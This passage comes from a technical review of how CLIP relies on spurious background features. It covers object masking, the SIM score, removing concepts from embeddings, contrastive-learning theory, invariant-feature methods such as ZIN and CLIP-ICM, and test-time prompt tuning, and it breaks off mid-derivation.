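The way the pictures were made probably exaggerates both the low score before masking and the high score after it. Choosing pairs that CLIP confuses, and then putting the animals in misleading places, lowers the first score. The 42.00% is therefore accuracy on a deliberately difficult case and doesn't measure how often backgrounds mislead CLIP in ordinary use. Synthetic images probably raise the second score, because an image generator prompted for a spider tends to produce a typical one in full view, and the filtering removes many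 of its failures. Photographs of wild animals often show them less clearly. On the natural photographs of CounterAnimal, isolating the animal from its background closed less than half of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

The averages also suggest that swapping habitats misled CLIP about only one animal in each pair. CamelDeer has an average of 83.20% and a worst group of 66.40%. If it consists of two groups of equal size, CLIP scored 100% on the other group, both before and after masking. On SpiderCrab, the same calculation gives 90.0% for the other group before masking and 92.4% after. Part of the harder animal's low score could come from a general preference for one of the two names, although masking wouldn't have helped so much if that were the only cause.

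### Why Waterbirds recovers less

Masking the background left CLIP ViT-B/32 with a worst-group accuracy of 51.53% on Waterbirds, close to chance. The masks may partly explain this, because Ma and colleagues describe using bounding boxes, and a box around a bird also contains some of the water or forest behind it. But they also used SAM on SpiderCrab and CamelDeer, where masking worked well. AlphaCLIP, which also uses a mask, showed the same pattern in their tests, with worst-group accuracy of 86.00% on SpiderCrab and 84.40% on CamelDeer but only 43.15% on Waterbirds.

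The class names are a more likely explanation. "Spider" and "crab" are everyday words for animals with distinctive shapes. "Waterbird" covers gulls, ducks and many other birds that look quite different but share a habitat. When the background is masked, CLIP has to match a gull with a word associated mostly with the water that was removed.

Results from Rubinstein and colleagues support the view that CLIP's embedding retains information about the bird. The ViT-L/14 model's worst-group accuracy on unmasked pictures was about 50 points higher when they had it choose among bird species than when Ma and colleagues had it choose between "waterbird" and "landbird". The two tests differ in other ways, but such a large gap would be hard to explain if the embedding had lost that information.

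This is better evidence for the premise than the masking, because it comes from unaltered pictures. It also shows that different text can bring out the information. However, replacing the two class names with a long list of species is a much bigger change than test-time prompt tuning makes.

Tuning could also achieve more than masking does, since SEraser's reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is higher than that of masking. Masking can also lower average accuracy. When Ma and colleagues masked Waterbirds images for BLIP-2, another vision-language model, worst-group accuracy rose from 28.19% to 35.05%, but average accuracy fell from 57.65% to 54.38%.

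### Masking on eight benchmarks

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, found much greater damage when they tested a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. Their method finds the object without a trained segmentation model. It sorts the embeddings of an image's patches into three clusters, treats one cluster as the object and blacks out the rest. To save computation, it then encodes only half of the masked image's patches.

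The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last column is a score that Zawish and Davy use to predict the effect of masking.

| Benchmark | What defines the groups | Original | Masked | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Class and background | 50.8 | 67.3 | +0.044 |
| UrbanCars | Class and background | 22.8 | 40.3 | +0.051 |
| MetaShifts | Class and scene (11 scenes) | 86.7 | 52.2 | +0.025 |
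| CelebA | Hair colour and gender | 79.6 | 64.7 | −0.019 |
| ImageNet-9 | Original or swapped background | 87.5 | 26.3 | −0.021 |
| OxfordPets | Class only | 52.6 | 0.0 | −0.024 |
| Caltech101 | Class only | 22.2 | 0.0 | −0.019 |
| ImageNet-D | Class only | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.016 |

Zawish and Davy summarise this as a range from a relative gain of 82.5%, on UrbanCars, to a relative loss of 100%. (The table's UrbanCars figures, averaged over three runs, give a gain of 77%.) The losses of 100% occur on OxfordPets and Caltech101, where each class is its own group, so a single class that the model always gets wrong, such as one breed of cat or dog in OxfordPets, brings the score to zero. The damage extends well beyond a few classes, as average accuracy over the eight benchmarks fell from 79.9% to 48.2%.

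Removing half the patches is not the main cause. Masking alone gave 66.5% on Waterbirds, 39.3% on UrbanCars and 65.2% on CelebA, close to the results of the full method. FastV, a pruning method that drops half the patches without masking anything, left ImageNet-9 at 85.3% and OxfordPets at 52.6%.

On CelebA, a collection of portraits, masking the background can't remove the spurious feature, because that feature is the person's gender, which is visible in the face. On ImageNet-9, OxfordPets and Caltech101, the masks are the most likely problem, since a method that keeps one cluster out of three can easily cut away part of the object or keep the wrong cluster. The colour of the masked area also matters. Changing the fill from black to greyscale moved worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 17.0% below the original to 5.9% above it, in relative terms, but on ImageNet-9 it only reduced the loss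 from 63.2% to 50.4%.

These failures are therefore only weak evidence against the premise of Ma and colleagues. A rise in accuracy after masking shows that CLIP could already recognise the object, but a fall doesn't show that it couldn't, because CLIP may recognise the intact object and fail only on what the mask leaves of it.

### Spurious inversion and the SIM score

Zawish and Davy attribute the mixed results to what they call spurious inversion. In every group of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, they report that patches showing the background are more similar to the prompt naming the object than patches showing the object itself. For example, patches of water are more similar to "a photo of a bird" than patches of the bird in front of it. They argue that birds vary a great deal in species and pose, while the scenery behind them varies less, so training on captions ties the scenery more consistently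 to the word "bird".

They turn this into a score, the Spurious Inversion Metric (SIM). For a dataset $D$ with $G$ groups,

$$\text{SIM}(D)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\bar s_{\text{bg}}(g)-\bar s_{\text{fg}}(g)\big),$$

where $\bar s_{\text{bg}}(g)$ and $\bar s_{\text{fg}}(g)$ are the average similarities of background and foreground patches with a general text for the class, over the sampled images of group $g$. If SIM is positive, the background matches the text better than the object does, and the rule is to mask. The calculation needs no correct answers. It doesn't need the groups either, since 200 images drawn without regard to them gave the same sign on all eight benchmarks.

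The sign of SIM correctly predicted whether masking would help or hurt on seven of the eight, with MetaShifts as the exception. If each prediction were a coin toss, the chance of at least seven correct would be

$$\frac{\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{9}{256}\approx 0.035.$$

That p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is based on only eight datasets, and one more miss would raise it to 0.145. One of the seven correct predictions is ImageNet-D, which counts as a correct prediction of harm even though accuracy was zero both before and after masking. Without it, the score is six out of seven and the p-value is 0.063, as Zawish and Davy point out.

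A coin flip is also a weak baseline. Under the same scoring, a rule that always predicts harm gets six out of eight, one fewer than SIM. Masking when SIM was positive and using FastV otherwise lowered average worst-group accuracy from the unaltered model's 50.3% to 49.4%, because of the large loss on MetaShifts.

There is a more basic problem with how the method decides which cluster is the object. Zawish and Davy take the cluster least similar to the text on datasets where they expect the background to be spurious, but reverse the rule on datasets such as CelebA, where the spurious feature belongs to the foreground. This nearly guarantees a positive SIM on the first group and a negative SIM on the second. Across six CLIP models, SIM was always positive on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and MetaShifts, where they expected masking to help, and always negative on the other five datasets. So the p-value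 may mostly measure how well they guessed in advance where masking would work.

The evidence for inversion has the same problem, but one of their comparisons avoids it. They also kept only the half of the patches most similar to the text, without identifying an object. On Waterbirds, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.8% to 18.5%, so the patches most similar to the text are clearly poor evidence about the bird there. But this kind of pruning hurt performance on seven of the eight benchmarks, including at least four where SIM is negative. Similarity between a patch and a text may be a poor guide to the object with or without a spurious background, as the patch comparisons of Ranasinghe and colleagues also suggest.

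### Removing background concepts from the embedding

Masking can't show that the original embedding holds the right features, because even a perfect mask changes the picture and therefore the embedding. The details that distinguish a spider from a crab might be present in the embedding of the cut-out animal but missing from that of the animal on the beach. Ruling this out requires working on the original picture's embedding.

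Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, did this by splitting embeddings into 50 parts that they call concepts. They put the embeddings of $n$ images into a table with one row per image and, for ViT-B/32, 512 columns. After some rescaling, they apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions along which the rows vary most. Keeping the 50 most important directions gives

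$$A\approx UDV^{\top},$$

where the columns of $V$ are the directions, and each row of $UD$ contains the amounts of them in one image. These directions tend to mix unrelated things, such as furniture and animals. But any rotation $R$ of the 50 directions describes the data equally well, since

$$UDV^{\top}=(UDR)(VR)^{\top}.$$

This freedom lets them choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. They use Varimax, which makes the amounts as uneven as possible, so each image has a lot of a few concepts and almost none of the rest. On ImageNet, one of the resulting concepts was butterflies feeding on flowers.

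To check that they weren't finding patterns in noise, Zhao and colleagues rotated each image's row at random and compared the result with the original. On ImageNet, the original had significantly more structure than the rotated versions. Embeddings of pure noise showed no significant difference, with p-values from 0.55 to 0.81.

To find the background concepts in Waterbirds, they wrote descriptions that combine different birds with different backgrounds, and compared them with each concept. If the best matches had the same background but different birds, they treated the concept as background. They then set its amount to zero in every image, rebuilt the embeddings from the other concepts, and classified them in the usual way with "a landbird" and "a waterbird". The results, in per cent, were:

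| Embedding | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 38.1 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5 | 39.0 |
| Rebuilt without background concepts | 89.6 | 60.7 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6 percentage points. Compressing the embeddings did not cause this gain, since compression alone added only 0.9 points (middle row). So the original embedding contained enough information about the bird to correct many of the errors. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the worst group may be small. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 Waterbirds images, which is the size of the training set, and the smallest group in that set has only 56. If that was the worst group, the 60.7% accuracy has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is too small to explain the gain.

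The gains on their other two datasets are less convincing. On CelebA, where they removed concepts related to eyeglasses, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything had already given 74.9%. On iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs, accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8%. But recall, the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly, averaged only 0.006 over the 182 classes. A model that gave every image the same label would average $1/182\approx 0.0055$, so most of the improvement may come from predicting a common class more often.

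### Errors caused by words

*From What to How* also splits embeddings into parts, but uses the parts to find out why CLIP gives a high score to the wrong class. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each embedding as a sum of at most 64 components chosen from a set of 30,000. If $a_j$ is the strength of component $j$ in an image, and $y$ is the similarity between the image and a class text, then the contribution of that component is

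$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

The middle expression is the drop in similarity when the component is removed. The expression on the right uses the slope of $y$ to estimate this drop for all components at once. Unlike CCI's heat maps, which highlight regions of the picture, this estimate points to a component of the embedding.

For each ImageNet class, the method records how much every component usually contributes on images of that class. It then looks at images of other things that nevertheless score highly for the class name. If a component contributes over three standard deviations more than usual there, the method flags it for a person to inspect. For a ViT-B/16, this led to more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

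| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound nouns | 78 | "Egyptian cat" |
| Words with several meanings | 76 | "Crane", the bird or the machine |
| Spurious visual features | 57 | |
| Text printed in the image | 21 | |

About a quarter of the cases are therefore shortcuts as Ma and colleagues define them. These figures count distinct faults, not misclassified images, so a few spurious features could still cause more errors than all the ambiguous words together. But they do show that CLIP can fail for reasons unrelated to the background. If the word "crane" matches both a bird and a machine, removing the background won't show which one the user meant. Better wording might, and *From What to How* reports that more detailed prompts made CLIP more robust, especially against printed text.

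### From removing a concept to tuning a prompt

The Waterbirds result shows that the information is present, but Zhao and colleagues obtained it by changing the image embedding, which prompt tuning can't do. There is, however, an equivalent change on the text side. If an image embedding is a sum of concepts $c_j$ in amounts $\alpha_j$, its similarity with a text embedding $t$ is, up to a scaling factor,

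$$x\cdot t=\sum_j \alpha_j\,(c_j\cdot t).$$

Each term is the amount of the concept in the image multiplied by how well the concept matches the text. Setting either factor to zero removes the term.

Suppose CLIP scores a photo of a spider on a beach 0.28 for "spider" and 0.29 for "crab", so it answers "crab". Suppose also that the image contains the concept "sand" in the amount 0.2, and that sand matches the text for "crab" with 0.15 and the text for "spider" with 0.05. Sand then adds 0.03 to the crab score and 0.01 to the spider score. Without it, "crab" scores 0.26 and "spider" 0.27, and CLIP answers "spider". We can remove sand's effect by taking it out of the image embedding or by changing both text embeddings so that neither matches sand.

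So the experiment also implies that some text embeddings would give the same correction, but it doesn't show whether any prompt can produce them. Prompt tuning can change the text embeddings only through the shared context vectors. There may be no setting of those vectors that removes the association with sand from the "crab" embedding and keeps the rest of what it encodes about crabs.

Even if there is one, something has to guide the tuning towards it. Zhao and colleagues knew that the background was the problem and wrote their descriptions accordingly. *From What to How* used even more information to correct a linear classifier that detects melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP-style model for skin lesions. The classifier had learned to treat a red hue in the image as a sign that the lesion was not melanoma. Adding red to the test images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to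 59.9%. After it was retrained on embeddings with random amounts of the red component added, the drop was 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The image encoder stayed the same, so its embeddings must already have contained enough information for a classifier to rely much less on the red hue. But the retraining used labelled images and depended on someone having already identified the shortcut, and test-time tuning has no labels.

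## What theory says about learning and removing shortcuts

Theory helps explain why training links backgrounds to class names, under what conditions a change to the text can undo the link, and what information a method needs to find that change.

### How captions link backgrounds to class names

Suppose a training batch contains pictures of a cow on grass and a cow on a beach, each with a caption naming the animal and the place. The word "cow" fits both pictures, so CLIP can match them to the right captions only by encoding the place. If the batch also contains a horse on grass, CLIP has to encode the animal too. Training on such captions therefore favors embeddings that encode both object and scene. This becomes harmful only when one scene appears mostly with one class, as grass does with cows.

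Wang and colleagues analyse this in a simple model. Each picture has a class $y$ and a background $a$, each equal to $1$ or $-1$, and the background matches the class with probability $p$. The object feature is $o=y+\text{noise}$ and the background feature is $b=\mu a+\text{noise}$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the background and the noise terms have standard deviations $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_b$, respectively. The caption carries the same two features as the picture. Both encoders are linear, and they are trained with a simplified contrastive loss that is lower when true pairs are more similar than mismatched ones.

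With enough data, the best encoders give a picture $(o,b)$ and a text $(o',b')$ a similarity proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix}o & b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma_o^2 & \mu(2p-1)\\ \mu(2p-1) & \mu^2+\sigma_b^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}o'\\ b'\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry of the matrix is the average product of one picture feature and one caption feature in the training data. The shortcut is in the entry $\mu(2p-1)$, which makes the picture's background count towards matching the picture to the object in the caption. This entry is zero only if $p=1/2$, when background and class are unrelated.

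With $\mu=2$, $p=0.95$, $\sigma_o=1$ and $\sigma_b=0.5$, the model classifies by the sign of $2o+1.8b$ when the text names only the object. It is correct on 99.5% of pictures with a matching background but only 23% of those with the other background. Its accuracy on data like the training data is 95.7%, compared with 84.1% for a model that uses only the object. The background therefore helps a lot during training, and nothing in the loss penalizes its use.

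The theorem of Wang and colleagues gives conditions under which the model is wrong on about half or more of the mismatched pictures. The background must match the class almost always, be less noisy than the object, and have a strength of at least $\mu=(\sigma_o^2+2)/2$. (Their proof has $2\mu p-1$ where this report uses $\mu(2p-1)$. The two agree only for $\mu=1$, but the conclusion also holds with $\mu(2p-1)$.) These conditions are demanding, so the theorem covers only strong shortcuts, and it doesn't establish how common they are in web data.

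The same model is also consistent with Ma and colleagues' claim, because the right text can remove the shortcut that training created. With the numbers above, the text $(1,-0.42)$, which combines the object with a little of the opposite background, gives a score of about $1.24\,o$. This score doesn't depend on the background, so accuracy is 84.1% whether or not the background matches. However, real encoders are deep networks and may discard details of the object that this linear model keeps.

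### Does the contrastive objective protect against shortcuts?

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's objective makes models no more robust than ordinary supervised training does. Their theorem doesn't cover supervised models, so only their experiments support the comparison.

For the main one they built ColoredCOCO, which has nine classes of everyday objects on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the pictures in each class have that class's own colour, and the rest have colours drawn from a set of ten. In the shifted test set, each class appears on the colours that belong to the other eight. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on the training set in three ways: with captions that name the object, with captions that name the object and the colour, and as a supervised classifier without captions. Accuracy is in per cent:

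| Encoder | Training | Same mix of colours | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.67 | 68.33 |
| ResNet-50 | Captions, object | 95.67 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Captions, object and colour | 94.11 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 94.44 | 5.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.11 | 71.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions, object | 97.89 | 21.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions, object and colour | 97.11 | 1.67 |
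| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 94.78 | 1.33 |

Random guessing would give 11% accuracy on the shifted set. Most of the fine-tuned models score far below that, so they systematically predict the class that the colour was paired with in training. Before fine-tuning, the colours hardly mattered, because CLIP had not learned to connect them with these objects. The correlation in the fine-tuning data created the shortcut, with or without captions. The ViT-B/16 fine-tuned with object captions is a partial exception, at 21.00% against 1.33% for the supervised version, but with the ResNet-50, the supervised version did better. Accuracy on the shifted set was lower in both encoders when captions named the colour, although such captions might be expected to help the model keep colour and object apart.

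The fine-tuned models still recognised the objects. They all scored above 94% on pictures with the training mix, where colour alone can give the right answer on little more than 80%. They must have used the object when the colour was no help, and relied on the colour when the two disagreed. Ma and colleagues describe this kind of failure in CLIP.

CLIP's text encoder may understand captions too poorly to benefit from them, so Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment with coloured handwritten digits, in which they replaced the text encoder with a perfect code for the digit and the colour. The contrastive objective then becomes two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour, and the results were similar to those of supervised training. This is unsurprising, because the digit task is itself a supervised task with the same spurious colour.

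The experiments make it unlikely that any robustness advantage of CLIP comes from its training objective. CLIP may still be more robust in practice for other reasons, such as more varied training data.

### What a tuned prompt can change

Prompt tuning leaves the image embedding $z$ as it is and changes the text embeddings. With two classes, whose text embeddings are $t_1$ and $t_2$, the probabilities depend only on $(t_1-t_2)\cdot z$, and CLIP picks the first class when this is positive. Let $d=t_1-t_2$. If the image embedding is the sum of an object part $z_o$ and a background part $z_b$, then

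$$d\cdot z=d\cdot z_o+d\cdot z_b.$$

To make CLIP rely on the object, tuning has to find a $d$ for which the background term is close to zero and the object term is still large and has the right sign.

That is possible in this two-dimensional example, where the vectors are not scaled to length 1. Class 1 is "spider" and class 2 is "crab". A spider contributes $(1,1)$ to the embedding and a beach contributes $(0,2)$, so a spider on a beach is at $(1,3)$. If $d=(0.2,-0.1)$, the object term is $0.1$ and the background term is $-0.2$, so the total is $-0.1$ and CLIP predicts "crab". If tuning changes $d$ to $(0.2,0)$, the object term rises to $0.2$ and the background term becomes $0$, so CLIP predicts "spider". If a crab contributes $(-1,1)$, a crab on the same beach is at $(-1,3)$ and scores $-0.2$ after tuning, so CLIP still classifies it correctly.

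In the second case, a spider contributes $(0,-1)$, a crab $(0,1)$ and a beach $(0,2)$. All three lie on one line, and for the spider on the beach

$$d\cdot z_b=-2\,(d\cdot z_o)$$

whatever $d$ is. Any text pair that ignores the beach also ignores the spider. The spider on the beach is at $(0,1)$ and the crab on the beach at $(0,3)$, which point the same way, so CLIP must give both the same label. Tuning could reverse $d$ and label the spider correctly, but it would then call the crab a spider as well. A corrected label on a single image is therefore no proof that the model has started to use the object.

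Between these cases, the angle $\theta$ between the object part and the background part determines how much is left to work with. Among all $d$ of length 1 that ignore the background, the largest possible object term is

$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert=1,\;d\cdot z_b=0} d\cdot z_o=\lVert z_o\rVert\sin\theta.$$

At 45 degrees, as in the first example, 71% of the object part is usable, but at 10 degrees only 17% is. An exact overlap is unlikely because CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. A near overlap is more plausible for classes defined largely by habitat, and "waterbird" may be one of them.

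This calculation allows any $d$ at all, whereas prompt tuning can change $d$ only through the shared context vectors. If a small change $\delta$ to them moves the two text embeddings by $J_1\delta$ and $J_2\delta$, the decision changes by

$$\big((J_1-J_2)\,\delta\big)\cdot z.$$

A change that moves both texts equally has no effect on the prediction. Adding "on a beach" to both prompts may bring both texts closer to the picture without changing which one is closer. Tuning can help only to the extent that the same context acts differently on "spider" and "crab". With $K$ classes the constraint is tighter, because one context must make the background term small in all $K-1$ comparisons between the right class and the others.

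Choosing the direction is also a problem. CLIP's probabilities for the whole picture depend on the sum $d\cdot z$, so an objective computed from those probabilities alone can't separate the object term from the background term. In the first example, the total before tuning is $-0.1$. Tuning can satisfy an objective that rewards confidence by changing this total to $-0.3$, which increases the probability CLIP assigns to "crab" for a picture of a spider.

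### When data can identify the invariant feature

One might hope that with enough data, a method could work out for itself which feature is invariant. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this is impossible in general, even with labels. Their counterexample has two features, which we can think of as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. Each may or may not agree with the label:

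| Shape agrees | Colour agrees | Share of data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75 |
| Yes | No | 11.25 |
| No | Yes | 21.25 |
| No | No | 3.75 |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares. In the first, the shape determines the label, with 25% noise, and the colour follows the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, so shape is invariant and colour is spurious. In the second, the colour determines the label, with 15% noise, and the shape follows the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, which reverses the roles. A learner that sees only the mixture can't tell which process produced it, and whichever feature it relies on is spurious in one of the two cases.

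Lin and colleagues use the term "environments" for parts of the data, like these halves, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label at different rates. If the learner is given the half each example came from, it can distinguish the two processes. Under the first process, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both halves, while the rate for colour differs between them. Under the second, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both halves, and the rate for shape differs.

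They tested this with two versions of a digit dataset, one for each process. At test time the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy is in per cent:

| Method | Knows the environments | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

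LfF (learning from failures) gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, and EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers the environments from a biased model's behaviour. On the version where shape is invariant, EIIL does as well as IRM (invariant risk minimisation), which is given the true environments. On the other version it fails badly, because it implicitly assumes that the feature an ordinary model relies on is the spurious one. Testing only on the first version would therefore wrongly suggest that EIIL can identify the invariant feature.

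The general theorem extends this to any such mixture in which the spurious features carry information about the label: one can always find another process that gives the same data but has different invariant features. A way out is extra information $Z$ about each example, such as when or where someone took the photograph. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses $Z$ to divide the data into environments in which the spurious features are as unstable as possible. Write $H(Y\mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, $X_v$ for the invariant features and $\rho(Z)$ for a division based on $Z$. Given some further technical assumptions, ZIN finds the invariant features if two conditions hold:

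$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every division }\rho,$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for every spurious feature }X_s\text{ and some }\rho.$$

The first condition is that the environment adds no information about the label once the invariant features are known. The second is that, for every spurious feature, some division of the data into environments reveals that it is spurious. Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN to work. The first fails if the method can freely assign examples to environments based on their features and labels, so a learner can't construct the environments from its training data alone.

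The quality of $Z$ also matters in practice. Lin and colleagues trained a model to recognise smiling faces in CelebA portraits, where smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test. ZIN had the same accuracy with one annotation per image, such as whether the person is young, but reached 67.3% with seven. IRM, with gender as the environment, reached 75.0%.

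### A linear map from CLIP to invariant factors

*Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies this line of thought to CLIP. It assumes that a picture comes from invariant factors $z_{\text{inv}}$, such as the shape of a wing, and variant factors $z_{\text{var}}$, whose distribution changes with the environment, and that no two settings of the factors give the same picture. It also assumes an ideal encoder that recovers these factors, and that CLIP agrees with it on the relative similarity of a picture to the two texts in each of $D+1$ suitable text pairs, where $D$ is the length of the embedding. Then CLIP's image embedding is

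$$f(x)=A\begin{pmatrix}z_{\text{inv}}\\ z_{\text{var}}\end{pmatrix}$$

for some invertible matrix $A$. Since $A$ has an inverse, the rows of $A^{-1}$ that belong to the invariant factors form a matrix $A_{\text{inv}}$ with $z_{\text{inv}}=A_{\text{inv}}f(x)$. So a linear map to the invariant factors exists.

An invertible $A$ means that the embedding has lost nothing, but this follows from the assumption that CLIP agrees with the ideal encoder, which the paper supports only by pointing to CLIP's strong performance. The result therefore doesn't prove Ma and colleagues' premise that CLIP's embedding holds the right features. If CLIP confuses two species because it never learned to tell them apart, the assumption is false for those species.

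Knowing that $A_{\text{inv}}$ exists doesn't help to find it. For that, the method needs pairs of pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the same invariant factors and different variant ones. Every such pair must satisfy

$$A_{\text{inv}}\big(f(x_1)-f(x_2)\big)=0.$$

The map should erase the direction given by the difference between the two embeddings. CLIP-ICM uses many pairs to fit a projection that brings the two embeddings in each pair together and keeps as much of the rest of the embeddings as possible. It keeps the rest because its guarantee of a lower worst-case error holds only if the invariant factors carry enough information.

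CLIP-ICM makes its pairs by altering the colours of pictures from the training environments, converting them to greyscale or blurring them. It also makes pairs of captions by using a language model to rewrite descriptions of the pictures. With both kinds of pair and no classifier trained on top, average accuracy over five datasets with domain shifts rose from 68.2% to 76.4%. Accuracy on Terra Incognita, which has photographs of wild animals from several locations, rose from 34.2% to 52.5%. These gains are substantial, but they don't measure reliance on the background. A beach is still a beach after its colours change, so training on the altered pictures does little to make the method erase "beach". Colour also helps identify many bird species, so erasing it could remove an invariant feature.

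As with removing a concept, there is an equivalent change on the text side. CLIP-ICM applies the same map to the image and the text, and

$$(A_{\text{inv}}z)\cdot(A_{\text{inv}}t)=z\cdot(A_{\text{inv}}^{\top}A_{\text{inv}}\,t).$$

Apart from rescaling each text embedding, this amounts to replacing $t$ with $A_{\text{inv}}^{\top}A_{\text{inv}}\,t$. The theorem doesn't establish whether any prompt can produce that embedding.

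### One unlabelled test image

Test-time prompt tuning usually has one image and no label, so it doesn't meet the conditions of either result. Lin and colleagues' conditions concern how well features predict the label, so they don't apply without labels. Even with a label, one image comes from only one environment. It can't show whether the correlation between sand and crabs varies across environments, so no division of the data can identify sand as spurious.

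The pairs that CLIP-ICM needs are also missing. A method can create altered copies of the test image, and $N$ copies, counting the original, differ in up to $N-1$ independent directions that it can erase. If every crop contains both the spider and some sand, the sand looks just as invariant as the spider. A crop that cuts off part of the spider is worse, because erasing the difference would remove information about the animal.

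Test-time tuning may still work despite these limits. Lin and colleagues' theorem is about learning from a dataset alone, whereas CLIP has already learned from its captions, and the user supplies the words "spider" and "crab". A method can also use a segmentation model, or assume that the object is near the centre and the edges show background. Such an assumption takes the place of the known environments that IRM needs, and the method will fail on images where the assumption is false, such as portraits from CelebA, where the spurious feature is in the face itself.

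## Trials of tuning the prompt towards confident predictions

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) assumes that the views on which CLIP is most confident are the ones that show the object, so it needs no segmentation model. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* that a crop CLIP is unsure about may have lost the part of the picture that matters. This is plausible if the background gives little information about the class. It is much less plausible for a spider on a beach, because a crop of bare sand may still make CLIP confidently predict "crab".

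### How TPT works

In the main setting of Shu and colleagues, TPT does the following for each test image:

1. Start with the prompt "a photo of a", whose four words give four context vectors.
2. Make 63 random crops of the image, enlarge each to full size, and add the original, for 64 views in total.
3. Classify every view, compute the entropy of each prediction, and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, which is six views.
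4. Average the class probabilities of these six views and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Change the context vectors by one optimisation step that lowers this entropy.
6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then go back to "a photo of a" for the next image.

If $S$ is the set of views that TPT keeps, the quantity it lowers is

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k,\qquad \bar p_k=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p(k\mid x_i).$$

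Because the entropy is computed after averaging the views' predictions, the objective favours prompts that make the views agree as well as prompts that make CLIP confident. If three views gave "spider" with certainty and three gave "crab" with certainty, each prediction would have an entropy of zero, but their average would be split evenly and have the highest possible entropy, 0.69.

One step is enough to change the prompt noticeably, even when the predictions for the views are already nearly certain. The optimiser, AdamW, scales its first step so that each number in the context vectors moves by about the learning rate, here 0.005, almost regardless of how small the gradient is. Shu and colleagues gained another 0.4 points from a second step and found no significant gain from further steps.

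Resetting the prompt to the original for each image prevents errors from building up. *DynaPrompt* (2025) tracked accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, in blocks of 200 images. TPT's accuracy stayed stable because it tunes the prompt for each image independently. Tuning one prompt continuously over all the images led to what the paper calls prompt collapse.

### The original gains

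Shu and colleagues tested TPT on four sets of images that differ from ImageNet's: newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, TPT raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 60.81%. Nearly half of this gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 47.87% to 54.77%. Averaging 80 prompt templates without any tuning reached 59.42% and did slightly better than TPT on the sketches and renditions.

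Choosing the confident views accounts for about half of TPT's benefit. With a ResNet-50 encoder, CLIP's average accuracy on the four sets was 40.69%. TPT raised it to 42.28% with all the views and to 43.89% with only the most confident ones, so confidence is a useful guide to which crops to trust on these images. But none of the four sets groups its images by background, so the gains don't show whether TPT made CLIP rely more on the object.

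### When the most confident views show the background

In a simplified example, TPT gets four views of a picture of a landbird in front of water and keeps the two most confident. Two views show mostly water, and CLIP gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on each (entropy 0.20). The other two show mostly the bird, and CLIP gives "landbird" 0.70 on each (entropy 0.61). TPT therefore keeps the two water views. Their averaged prediction is 0.95 for "waterbird", and the easiest way to lower its entropy is to raise that probability.

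At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a probability of 0.95 requires a lead of only 0.029 in similarity, so small changes to the text embeddings matter. Suppose the whole picture gives "landbird" a lead of 0.002, a probability of 0.55, and the tuning step shifts the difference in similarity by 0.005 towards "waterbird" in every view. On the water views, the probability of "waterbird" rises to 0.97 and the entropy falls to 0.14, as the objective requires. On the whole picture, the probability of "waterbird" rises to 0.57, so TPT changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

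Using all four views wouldn't have helped here, because their average also favours "waterbird", at 0.625. Selection does more damage when the background views are a small minority. If 58 of TPT's 64 views showed mostly the bird and six showed mostly water, with the same probabilities as before, the average over all 64 would give "landbird" 0.64, but TPT would keep only the six water views.

The mathematics of the step shows when TPT can change an answer. With two classes, let $p_i$ be the probability of the first class on view $i$, $z_i$ the embedding of that view, and $d$ the difference between the two text embeddings. If $d$ could move freely, a small gradient step would change it by an amount proportional to

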